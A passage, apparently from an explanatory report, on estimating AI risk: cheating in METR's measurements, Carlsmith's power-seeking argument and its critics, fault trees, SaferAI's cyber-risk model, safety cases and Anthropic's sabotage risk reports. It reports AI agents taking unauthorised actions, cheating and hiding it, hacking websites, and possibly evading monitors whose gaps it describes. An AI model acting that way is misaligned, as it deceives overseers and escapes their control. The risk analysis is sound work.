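| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
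| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure, which makes sense if the question is whether the model can do the work it has been given. Someone who wants to know what the model could achieve by any means has a reason to count it as success. More data would not settle which way to count it. METR considered none of the three numbers robust. Its conclusion that the model was not far beyond its rivals was a reasonable judgement based on other test scores and the general trend in AI, rather than a measurement.

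### Monitoring after release

Developers can reply that they don't need to settle everything before release, because they can keep measuring while people use the system. Real use supplies far more trials than any test, under the conditions that matter, and developers can correct faults as they appear. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability seen so far to estimate how much longer a model can run at low risk. Developers could also release a model to a few users first and expand only if nothing goes wrong.

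This reply is strong for failures that people can survive and repair, but gradual release gives little protection against other failures. By the rule of three, after a million uses without a failure, the true rate could still be three in a million. If the developer then allows ten million more uses, the evidence so far is compatible with about 30 failures. That may be acceptable if a failure is a rude answer or a deleted file, but not if a single failure could be a catastrophe, because the developer would learn from it only after the harm was done.

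Monitoring also has to detect failures in time. AISI's agents misbehaved between 25 and 28 July, but its security staff discovered this only on the 28th, through general monitoring of network traffic. They stopped all the runs within an hour. In the most serious case, a person outside AISI prevented harm by refusing to approve malicious code that an agent had submitted to a public software project.

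Minor failures can give warning of serious ones. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported cheating and concealment by GPT-5.6 Sol, because this suggested that the company would also notice more dangerous tendencies. But METR added that it might worry more if later models showed far fewer such problems, since they might have learned to evade detection. A developer can't tell from a clean record alone whether a model has become safer or better at hiding its failures.

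## Multiplying the steps of an argument

No AI has yet taken power from humanity, so researchers cannot estimate the probability of such an event by counting failures in tests. Another method is to break the event into steps that would all have to happen, estimate the probability of each assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the estimates. The multiplication is exact, but the estimates are usually judgements.

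### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known estimate of this kind while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he estimated the probability that by 2070 humans will permanently lose power to AI systems they no longer control. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from having power over people. He called these APS systems, for "advanced", "planning" and "strategically aware".

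| Premise, assuming the earlier ones are true | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It will be much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
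| 4. Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This will grow until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good the future can be | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises.

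He explained each number briefly. For the first premise, he relied on his own forecast of AI progress, informed by his colleagues' research, and invited readers to substitute theirs. For the third, he expected it to be very hard to build an AI that would never seek power under any circumstances, but he was much less sure that it would be hard to build one that behaves well in the circumstances it meets. For the fourth, he thought that smaller accidents would give warning and that companies would have strong reasons to prevent large ones. For the fifth, he noted that a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, is very far from humans losing control of the world. Other people can dispute these reasons, but the reasons do not establish 40% rather than 30% or 60%.

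Carlsmith called his estimate unstable and subjective, and thought his premises too imprecise for a prediction market. He worried that the scenario was "a very specific way things could go", since such detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong. He also expected to be biased in ways that are hard to correct, because most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

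### Where two people disagree

Changing the probabilities of two of Carlsmith's six premises is enough to change their product greatly. Here the third and fifth premises take three values each, while the other four keep the probabilities Carlsmith gave them.

| | Premise 5 at 20% | Premise 5 at 40% | Premise 5 at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise 3 at 20% | 1.3% | 2.6% | 5.1% |
| Premise 3 at 40% | 2.6% | 5.1% | 10.3% |
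| Premise 3 at 80% | 5.1% | 10.3% | 20.6% |

The highest result is sixteen times the lowest, though nobody would call any of these values unreasonable. When Carlsmith used low and high estimates for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to review the report, and a dozen of them published their comments. One was Nate Soares of MIRI, the institute that Goertzel had criticised over the Scary Idea. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares put the risk at 77%. He used a shorter version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix, which has three premises:

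| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems will be possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% |
| Unsafe ones will disempower humans, with catastrophic results | 20% | 95% |
| Product | 4.6% | 77% |

Soares's total is about 17 times Carlsmith's. His first number is 1.3 times Carlsmith's, his second 2.7 times and his third 4.75 times, so they disagree most about what happens once people start using unsafe systems.

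Soares thought that few AIs would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but not capable enough to kill everyone, so people would probably get no large warning. He also thought they would waste one if they got it. He pointed to the coronavirus pandemic, which he called a ten-trillion-dollar warning, and said he did not expect it to stop risky research on viruses. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but replied that much smaller disasters at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island had changed how countries treated nuclear power. He expected research bans and intense international coordination if an AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it.

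Because the estimate was split into steps, Carlsmith and Soares could see which question divided them most, and each then offered historical cases that bear on it. This is an advantage over the 2010 exchange between Goertzel and Salamon, in which the claim weakened from "almost sure" to "non-zero". Readers can also update one part of the estimate alone. A reader who is now certain that APS systems will arrive by 2070 can replace Carlsmith's 65% with 100%, which raises his total to 7.9%.

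### The multiple-stage objection

Yudkowsky has argued that people who break an event into many stages tend to get a probability that is far too low, an error he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". Soares applied this objection to Carlsmith's estimate of 5%. He argued that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about every step will give each a probability of around 50%, so the product for *n* steps will be close to 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Soares found it suspicious that Carlsmith's estimate lay between these figures.

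The coincidence is weak evidence, because many estimates would fall in so wide a range, and Carlsmith's six numbers vary from 40% to 95%. Soares's own numbers are better evidence. When he quickly assigned probabilities to all six premises, his total was 69% instead of 77%, and he concluded that he had not fully escaped the bias. Carlsmith's totals for three and six premises agree much more closely, but he had tried to make them consistent, so their agreement doesn't show that he avoided the bias.

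The more serious part of the objection is that the steps may share a cause. Suppose the world is equally likely to be hard or easy. In a hard world, each of three steps towards catastrophe independently has a 90% chance of happening, and in an easy world each has a 10% chance. Averaged over the two, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But the chance of all three steps happening is 0.9³, or 72.9%, in a hard world and 0.1³, or 0.1%, in an easy one, which averages to 36.5%.

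She could have reached 36.5% by multiplying if she had used the right conditional probabilities. If the first step happens, the world is probably a hard one, so the chance of the second rises to 82%. If both happen, the chance of the third rises to 89%, and 50% × 82% × 89% is 36.5%. Carlsmith states each premise as conditional on the earlier ones, so he did not assume that they are independent. But people may find it difficult to imagine that the early steps have happened, and so not raise the later probabilities enough.

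As an example of the fallacy, Soares pointed to an article in which the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the presidential nomination into stages. A candidate who survives the first stages has shown that he is better at campaigning than people thought, which should raise his chances in the rest. Trump won the nomination, although one outcome can't show that a low probability was wrong.

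Carlsmith agreed that premises can share causes, and was already considering a higher figure for premise 5 because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage may also tend to be worlds where humans lose control. But he denied that long arguments are always misleading. If someone predicts that on New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery, it is right to break the prediction into parts and multiply their probabilities. A forecast with few premises can hide how many conditions must be met. He thought that a good argument follows the real divisions in its subject, and that if several steps share a cause, the cause should become a premise. He thought three premises were close to the minimum for this subject, since people can reasonably be uncertain about when AI will arrive, how hard it will be to make safe, and whether humans will fail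 to make it safe, for largely separate reasons.

Soares also complained that whoever sets out the argument chooses which outcome requires every condition to hold, and this reply doesn't fully answer him. He illustrated the problem with an argument in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, making AI safe is fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and work on it competently. Someone who gives these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% gets a 22.5% chance of survival, and so a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Those three probabilities look no more extreme than Carlsmith's. Carlsmith correctly objected that people might survive without all three conditions, which lowers the risk. If they had a 40% chance of surviving when at least one condition failed, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 46.5%.

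In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland thought Carlsmith framed the task as avoiding a catastrophe, when people need to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He expected Carlsmith's framing to bias both Carlsmith and his readers towards low estimates.

### Routes the premises leave out

Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's steps gives the probability of one route to an outcome. Catastrophe could also follow if some of Carlsmith's premises were false. For example, scientists might build APS systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or less capable systems might seek power. Carlsmith therefore described his figure as a lower bound for catastrophes from power-seeking AI and thought such cases might add one or two percentage points. He did not include AI that gives too much power to the wrong people,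 or forms of AI failure that don't involve seeking power.

A reader of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post where Carlsmith shared the report, pointed out that defining a risk more narrowly lowers its probability. A person could lower her estimate for "misaligned AI" by moving some scenarios into a broader category of AI risks, without the world being any safer. The reader suggested also giving an estimate for the broader category, so that nobody takes false comfort from the narrow one.

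Soares also expected some catastrophes that the premises did not cover, mostly because people would use a dangerous system by accident or events would violate some condition in a way nobody predicted. Carlsmith doubted that such routes accounted for anything close to half of the risk. Neither could derive that share, for the same reason that nobody can use an argument to calculate the chance that it is flawed.

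### Two ways to average

Many people would rather give a range for each premise than a single number. *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay that a writer with the username Froolow entered for a prize in 2022, uses a distribution of probabilities for each premise. Froolow asked people who follow the subject for the probabilities of steps much like Carlsmith's, then used a computer to combine their answers into many artificial forecasts, which varied widely. Froolow concluded that there was a 33.2% chance that the risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI is below 1%, and a 7.6% chance that it is above 35%.

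The essay's headline figure was about 1.6%. The ordinary average of the same forecasts was 9.65%, about six times as high, and the difference comes entirely from the method of averaging.

A smaller case with two steps shows why. Each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the other's. Multiplying the two probabilities gives four equally likely results: 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their arithmetic mean is 25%.

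Froolow used the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 81% becomes 0.81/0.19, or about 4.26. The geometric mean of four odds is the fourth root of their product. Here it is about 0.143, which converts back to a probability of 12.5%, half the arithmetic mean.

If the four results describe four kinds of world we might live in, 25% is the right answer. Out of 400 worlds, 100 of each kind, we should expect 1 + 9 + 9 + 81 = 100 catastrophes. Someone who offered bets at 12.5% would lose money on average. Critics made this objection in the discussion below the essay. Froolow had spoken of the chance of living in a low-risk or high-risk world, and a person who doesn't know which world she is in should take the arithmetic mean.

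The geometric mean of odds is easier to defend if the four numbers are opinions from four equally well-informed people about the same event. It treats high and low opinions symmetrically, and some theoretical arguments and forecasting records support using it as a default. But it is very sensitive to extreme opinions, so one person's extreme confidence that catastrophe won't happen can nearly cancel out another's belief that it probably will. If the most optimistic of the four people says one in a million instead of 1%, the geometric result falls from 12.5% to 1.4%, while the arithmetic mean hardly changes, at 24.8%.

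Putting distributions on the steps shows the spread of possible results, but it doesn't change their arithmetic mean as long as the simulation draws the steps independently. The mean of the products then equals the product of the means. In the example, each step has an average probability of 50%, so the mean result is 50% × 50%, or 25%, with or without the distributions.

Froolow granted that there was a reasonable case for the arithmetic mean but said that the choice mattered less than the spread, since an action based on an average may suit none of the possible cases. If most worlds are fairly safe and a few are very dangerous, it might be worth finding out which kind we are in before spending money on safety. This is sensible, but a critic replied that it depends on what people can change. A 10% risk can be described as an even chance of 1% or 19%, or of 9.9% or 10.1%. The description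 affects what people should do only if it separates things they can influence from things they can't.

### A fault tree for Bostrom and Goertzel

Engineers use a fault tree to show how smaller failures combine to cause a large one. Researchers at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute built one, ASI-PATH, for artificial superintelligence (ASI). In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) used it to express Goertzel's dispute with Bostrom in numbers.

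In the tree, a catastrophe requires all six of these conditions: (1) superintelligence is possible, (2) someone starts an AI that improves itself, (3) people fail to contain it, (4) people fail to give it safe goals, (5) it fails to acquire safe goals by itself, and (6) nothing else can deter it. Baum and colleagues set the first, second and sixth to 100% for convenience and concentrated on the other three, where Bostrom and Goertzel disagreed.

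On containment, Bostrom warned that an AI might behave well while it is weak and turn against people once it is strong. Goertzel thought an AI with bad values would reveal them before it learned to lie convincingly, so people would have time to contain it. On safe goals, Bostrom considered human values much harder to give to an AI than simple aims such as calculating the digits of pi. Goertzel considered them harder to learn than most things, but not extraordinarily hard. On whether an AI would correct its own goals, Bostrom expected it to protect whatever goals it had. Goertzel suggested that very intelligent minds might converge on similar values, but allowed that people might find some of the results abhorrent.

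| Condition | Bostrom's view | Goertzel's view | Weight on Bostrom | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 60% | 50% | 10% | 51% |
| Humans fail to give safe goals | 90% | 40% | 30% | 55% |
| AI fails to give itself safe goals | 95% | 50% | 90% | 90.5% |
| Product | 51% | 10% | | 25% |

Baum and colleagues chose all of these numbers, including those in the columns for Bostrom and Goertzel. The weights reflect how much they agreed with each man. Goertzel had written that nobody knew enough to give even a rough number for some of Bostrom's claims, so he might not have accepted a column of percentages as his view.

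When Baum and colleagues gave Bostrom and Goertzel equal weight on every question, the total was 26%. This treats the three disputes as unrelated, so Bostrom could be right about one and Goertzel about another. If instead one of them is right about all three, and it is equally likely to be either, the total is the average of 51% and 10%, or about 31%. This is the problem of shared causes again, though the effect here is fairly small.

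Baum and colleagues say their numbers are mainly for illustration. They made the estimates with little effort and think some could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. They have no justification for setting three conditions to 100%, and they think the second, that someone starts a self-improving AI, should be much lower. Bostrom and Goertzel could also both be wrong, and allowing for other views could put the total probability almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

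The tree is more useful for comparing decisions. Bostrom favoured keeping a developing AI isolated from the outside world, while Goertzel wanted it to interact with many people so that it would learn their values. In the tree, isolation makes containment less likely to fail but may make people more likely to fail to give the AI safe goals. Suppose that isolation halves the probability of containment failing in the column for Goertzel, from 50% to 25%. The overall risk then falls only if the probability of failing to give the AI safe goals, which starts at 40%, stays below 80%. Researchers don't need to know the total risk to study whether isolation would raise that probability so much.

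### From benchmark scores to losses from cybercrime

A more recent model estimates how much AI adds to the cost of cyberattacks, a harm that people have already experienced many times. SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that works on AI risk management, led the project. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine scenarios, including phishing by amateurs, ransomware attacks on small companies and espionage by the most capable states.

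In each scenario, the expected loss in a year is a product of four factors:

number of attackers × attacks per attacker per year × chance that an attack succeeds × damage per success

The third factor is itself a product of probabilities, one for each step of an attack. An attacker who wants to hold a company's files to ransom has to get into its network, run malicious software there and gain further access, among other steps. Murray and colleagues took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do, and assumed that an attack fails if any of its steps fails.

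They filled in the model in three stages:

1. They estimated each factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI, using crime statistics, case studies and reports from security companies. An expert reviewed each scenario.
2. They chose two benchmarks to represent what an AI can do. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities.
3. They asked experts what value each factor would take if attackers could use an AI that solves tasks up to a given level of difficulty.

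The third stage, connecting test results to harm, rests on judgement. No measurement shows how many more companies criminals would attack if an AI could solve a certain puzzle. Some steps in an attack, such as deceiving employees, have little in common with the tasks in either benchmark.

The third stage also takes a lot of work. For ransomware attacks on small companies, each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of difficulty, and give a range and a reason for each of the 50 estimates. SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. They gave their estimates, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered as five invented experts. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

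To combine the estimates, a computer picks one expert, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times. Each result reflects a single expert's views, since an expert who is pessimistic about one factor may also be pessimistic about the others. This avoids the mixing of different experts' views in ASI-PATH.

In the model, the best AI of October 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios, and an AI that could solve every task in the benchmarks would raise them significantly further. But the size of the increase depended heavily on who had supplied the estimates. In the one scenario that both the human experts and the language model assessed, the experts' estimates implied a much larger increase, which could be more than ten times as large.

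Multiplication helps explain such a gap. The language model's estimates of the probabilities of individual steps were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower, by as much as 70%. Multiplying three estimates that are each 50% lower gives a result one-eighth as large.

The human experts also disagreed, more about quantities than about probabilities. One gave a value a third of the figure for a world without AI, apparently having ignored that figure. Their average loss was above the middle half of the simulated results, so a minority of very high values largely determined it. Reporting the median instead would have given a much less alarming number from the same answers.

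In the two remaining scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the model's expected losses were lower with AI than without it. Murray and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the language model's estimates reflected the possibility that the AI tools of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The other is that its estimates tended to leave out rare, very large losses that the estimates for a world without AI had included. If most attacks cost $1 million but one in a hundred costs $1 billion, the average cost is about $11 million, but an estimate that omits the rare case will be $1 million. Part of the apparent reduction may therefore come from how the language model expresses uncertainty rather than from any effect of AI on crime.

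Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. Like Carlsmith, they published their numbers so that experts could find the particular values they disagree with. Cyberattacks keep happening, so insurers and police can compare later losses with what the model implied, although the records are poor because attackers and victims both conceal a lot. They could then correct the estimates for individual factors, such as the number of attackers, which nobody can do for the estimate Carlsmith gave his fifth premise.

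## Safety cases and developers' risk reports

A company deciding whether to release an AI rarely has a single number to rely on. It has test results, records of how earlier models behaved, and some idea of how quickly its staff would notice trouble. A safety case combines such evidence into a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long used safety cases in nuclear power and aviation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) recounts that AISI made them a research topic in 2024 and that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks.

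### Claims, evidence and doubts

A safety case starts with a top claim and divides it into sub-claims until each is narrow enough to support directly with evidence. For example, the office that uses an AI agent to tidy customer databases might now keep backups, and want to claim that the chance of permanently losing a customer's record in a year of 1,000 tasks is at most one in 20,000. Its case might have three sub-claims.

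| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrongly deletes a record in at most 1 task in 100,000 | 300,000 test tasks without a wrongful deletion | Real records contain oddities that the test records lacked |
| The clerk stops at least 9 in 10 wrongful deletions | She stopped 49 of the 50 that a manager planted | She pays less attention after months without an error |
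| Staff can restore a deleted record at least 19 times in 20 | 60 successful restorations in 60 drills | The agent also has permission to delete the backups |

If all three sub-claims are true and the failures are unrelated, the chance of a permanent loss is at most 1,000 × 0.00001 × 0.1 × 0.05, which is one in 20,000.

Engineers call the entries in the last column defeaters, meaning reasons to think that a claim is false or that the evidence doesn't support it. Some defeaters concern the structure of the argument. For example, if the agent can ruin a record by overwriting it, all three sub-claims could be true and the top claim still false. Somebody has to think of overwriting, because you can't discover that it is missing by calculating with the probabilities of the three sub-claims.

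Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, considered the most advanced AI systems, for which the top claim is that the system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They distinguish four kinds of argument:

- Inability: the AI could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- Control: the AI might be capable of it, but measures such as monitoring and restricted access would stop it.
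- Trustworthiness: the AI could cause a catastrophe despite those measures, but it would not.
- Deference: the AI is far more powerful than today's systems, and people rely on credible AI advisers who judge it safe.

Arguments that a model is unable to cause serious harm are usually the easiest to support, since a developer can test what the model can do, but they stop working as models improve. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic expects the case against sabotage by an AI to rest mainly on the AI's limited abilities at first. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the case would add monitoring, restrictions on access and evidence that the model is not inclined to deceive. That last kind of evidence is the hardest to trust, because the model may know when it is being observed.

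### Anthropic's ratings

Anthropic published its first risk report in October 2025, as practice for obligations it expected to have later. The report covered sabotage risk, the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, for example by falsifying the results of AI safety research. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated this risk "very low, but not fully negligible" for the models then in use. Anthropic has since used similar words in risk reports and in system cards, the documents it publishes with each new model.

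| Published | Models | Rating of the risk from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Very low |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview |
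| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and an internal model, "Model 2" | Low |

These ratings cover only part of the risk from each model. In the report on Opus 4.6, for instance, Anthropic left out threats in which people's deliberate harmful actions are central. A rating can also depend on an earlier one. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, Anthropic reasons that the model is no more capable overall than Fable 5, whose risk it had already rated "very low", and that it has no new worrying traits. This is a reasonable shortcut, but any mistake in the rating of Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5.

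On its web page about the scaling policy, Anthropic (2026) says that its risk reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the reports give their overall verdicts in words. Anthropic began writing sabotage reports for its newest models before its policy required them because ruling out a certain level of ability in AI research had come to need assessments "more subjective than we would like", according to the same page.

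Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra because the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. "Cannot rule out" is no more informative as a statement of probability than the "non-zero risk" in Salamon's argument with Goertzel. It makes more sense as a rule for decisions, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to release the model.

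### How Anthropic reached "low"

In the August 2026 report, which covers events up to 15 July, Anthropic defines the risk from misalignment as the total expected catastrophic harm from "misaligned computations", minus the harm people prevent. A computation is misaligned if it could influence what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable, or contrary to the principles Anthropic has written for the model.

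Two of the argument's eight numbered claims narrow its scope. Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model planting backdoors in code, corrupting the training data of later models, or copying itself to outside computers. Claim 7 is that these pathways cover the danger well enough. Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. Anthropic then divides the remaining risk among three kinds of misalignment and expresses each part as a product of factors.

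| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Harm if it does | Share of harm not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen cases | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and severe, over a broad range of inputs | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and severe, only in particular contexts | Low, taken together with harm (Claim 4) | Same rating | Low (Claim 5) |

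The division into kinds and factors is true by definition, like the multiplication in Carlsmith's argument, so the conclusion depends entirely on the ratings. Some ratings are much better supported by evidence than others.

Claim 3 has the best support. If a model were misaligned across a broad range of inputs, some sign should have appeared in training, in tests or in Anthropic's own daily use. Earlier models trained in similar ways showed nothing so severe. Anthropic also deliberately trained some models to be misaligned, and their behaviour was easy to spot. The view that accidental misalignment would be as easy to spot is a judgement.

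The evidence for Claim 4 is weaker because every test could miss misalignment that appears only in rare contexts. Anthropic relies partly on a rough argument that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that its current models aren't capable enough to do so.

Claim 5 itself depends on a chain of claims. A model trying to cause harm would probably have to try many times, many of those attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors, the monitors would detect at least one, and staff would then stop it. If the monitors have a 10% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, the chance that they miss 30 in a row is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. But if the model makes all 30 attempts where there is no monitoring, that chance is 100%. Anthropic's automated monitors read most of the output of the coding tools its staff use most often and smaller samples of other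 traffic, and researchers check about 50 cases a week by hand. The company acknowledges that a sufficiently aware AI could in principle predict some of the gaps in monitoring.

Most of this relies on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to evade oversight deliberately without leaving signs. The evidence is that they do badly on tests that require them to reason without writing the reasoning down or to disguise their actions. If Claim 1 is true, Anthropic can treat the lack of visible sabotage as evidence that there is little sabotage. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims also fail if Claim 1 is false.

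Anthropic concluded that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it chose "low" because its uncertainty had grown, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the July incident at AISI, in which Mythos 5 took most of the unauthorised actions. Choosing "low" therefore allowed for the possibility that the argument was wrong, as the term P(X | not A) P(not A) does in the formula of Ord and colleagues, but Anthropic did not put a number on either probability.

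### What reviewers accepted and disputed

A safety case is useful to outsiders because they can dispute it one claim at a time. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews AI developers' documents at length, did this in *Anthropic Risk Report*, his review of the August report. He accepted Claim 1 for present models, and he agreed that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone undetected. He rejected Claim 6, that people would be somewhat likely to limit the harm if such misalignment had gone undetected. The misalignment would already have escaped detection, so it is strange to count on detecting its effects.

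Mowshowitz also rejected Claim 7. Anthropic listed eight dangers and explained how it had dealt with each, but it had designed its defences with those eight in mind. Success against them is therefore weak evidence of safety from a danger that nobody listed. The office in the example would make the same mistake if it cited its safeguards against deletion as evidence that it was safe from overwriting.

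His strongest objection is that Anthropic might not notice trouble. By his account, an AI had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during Anthropic's evaluations and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. This is direct evidence against the detection step in Claim 5. However, Anthropic missed a fault in its test set-up, and sabotage aimed at the company might be easier or harder to detect.

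Mowshowitz also found an inconsistency. Under Claim 8, one part of the total risk is "low". The total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so the arguments could not have supported "very low" for the whole. Anthropic's final rating avoids this problem. He would have been inclined to say "medium", and he ended up slightly less confident that the risk is low, because he had expected stronger arguments.

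Another part of the report shows how a sub-claim can fail without anyone noticing. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping make biological weapons were missing from contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. A safety case written in that period could have cited accurate tests showing that the filters worked well. Mowshowitz notes that in the same part of the report, Anthropic retroactively changed a February rating from "very low" to "low".

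METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's earlier reports. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was "low", though Anthropic had written "very low". METR (2026) reviewed the report on Opus 4.6 twice, because Anthropic revised it in between, and published both reviews with an account of the differences. In May, METR (2026) did the same for the section on automated research in the February 2026 Risk Report. For the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and used its own measurements of the model's abilities, but Anthropic decided what else METR could see.

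The August report had no such review when it appeared. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can request one but had not. The scaling policy acknowledges that parties may differ greatly on what good risk assessment is, and suggests that third parties should ultimately decide which safety arguments are adequate. METR has begun making its own assessments. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally.

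### Adding up the doubts

Suppose the office is 90% confident in each of its three sub-claims. This confidence is separate from the figure of one in 20,000, which follows if the sub-claims are true. How confident should the office be that all three are true?

The answer depends on how the doubts overlap. Imagine 100 equally likely versions of the office, with each sub-claim false in ten of them.

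- If the sub-claims are independent, all three are true in about 73 versions, because 0.9³ is 0.729.
- If the same ten versions make all three false, all three are true in the other 90.
- If no version makes more than one of them false, there are 30 bad versions, and all three are true in 70.

So the office can be between 70% and 90% confident in the whole set, and the individual figures can't narrow this any further. The lower limit holds however the claims are related. If *d*₁ is the doubt about the first claim, *d*₂ the doubt about the second, and so on, then:

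P(all *n* claims are true) ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

In slides from NCC Group (2024), Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on safety cases for many years, lists this "conservative sum of doubts" as one way to combine beliefs. It is safer than multiplying because it doesn't assume independence, but it quickly becomes uninformative as claims are added. With ten necessary claims at 90% each, the lower limit is zero. For 90% confidence in a case with 20 necessary claims, the average doubt about each could be only 0.5%. A low limit does not show that the system is dangerous. The office's records might survive the year even if all three sub-claims are false, just as a collider can be safe when the argument for its safety is flawed.

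Doubts combine differently when several lines of evidence support the same claim, because only one line has to be sound. But a mistake shared between them can remove most of the benefit, as it can with programs written by separate teams. Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four lines of argument, and at least some of them depend on Claim 1, so a reader who treats the four as independent will be too confident in Claim 3.

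Researchers have proposed more elaborate methods for calculating confidence in an argument. Some use networks of conditional probabilities, and others use alternatives to standard probability theory that set aside a share of belief for "don't know". In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a study for NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 such methods, by Rushby's (2017) count. They found that people who propose a method rarely test it with a controlled experiment or a study of past cases. The proposers usually work through one example in which the method gives a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway constructed counterexamples in which the methods give implausible answers, and they knew of little evidence that any method would be trustworthy when used by working safety engineers.

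Suppose someone calculates confidence in a safety case by averaging the confidence in its claims. With nine claims at 99% and one at 10%, the average is about 90%, even though the tenth claim is probably false and the case can't succeed without it. Adding trivial but well-supported claims would raise the average further. Nobody would notice this fault in an example where all the claims have similar support.

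This criticism does not apply to the sum of doubts, which follows from the basic rules of probability. But the 90% for each claim still has to come from data or judgement.

### Removing doubts before counting them

In their approach, Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, assign probabilities last. The writers of a case first search for defeaters and try to remove each one by changing the system, collecting more evidence or correcting the argument. They then record the remaining doubts and judge whether these are small enough to accept.

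In the office's case, a manager who worries that the agent might delete the backups could lower her confidence in the third sub-claim from 90% to 80%, or she could remove the agent's permission to delete them. Removing the permission makes the records safer and leaves her with one fewer risk to estimate.

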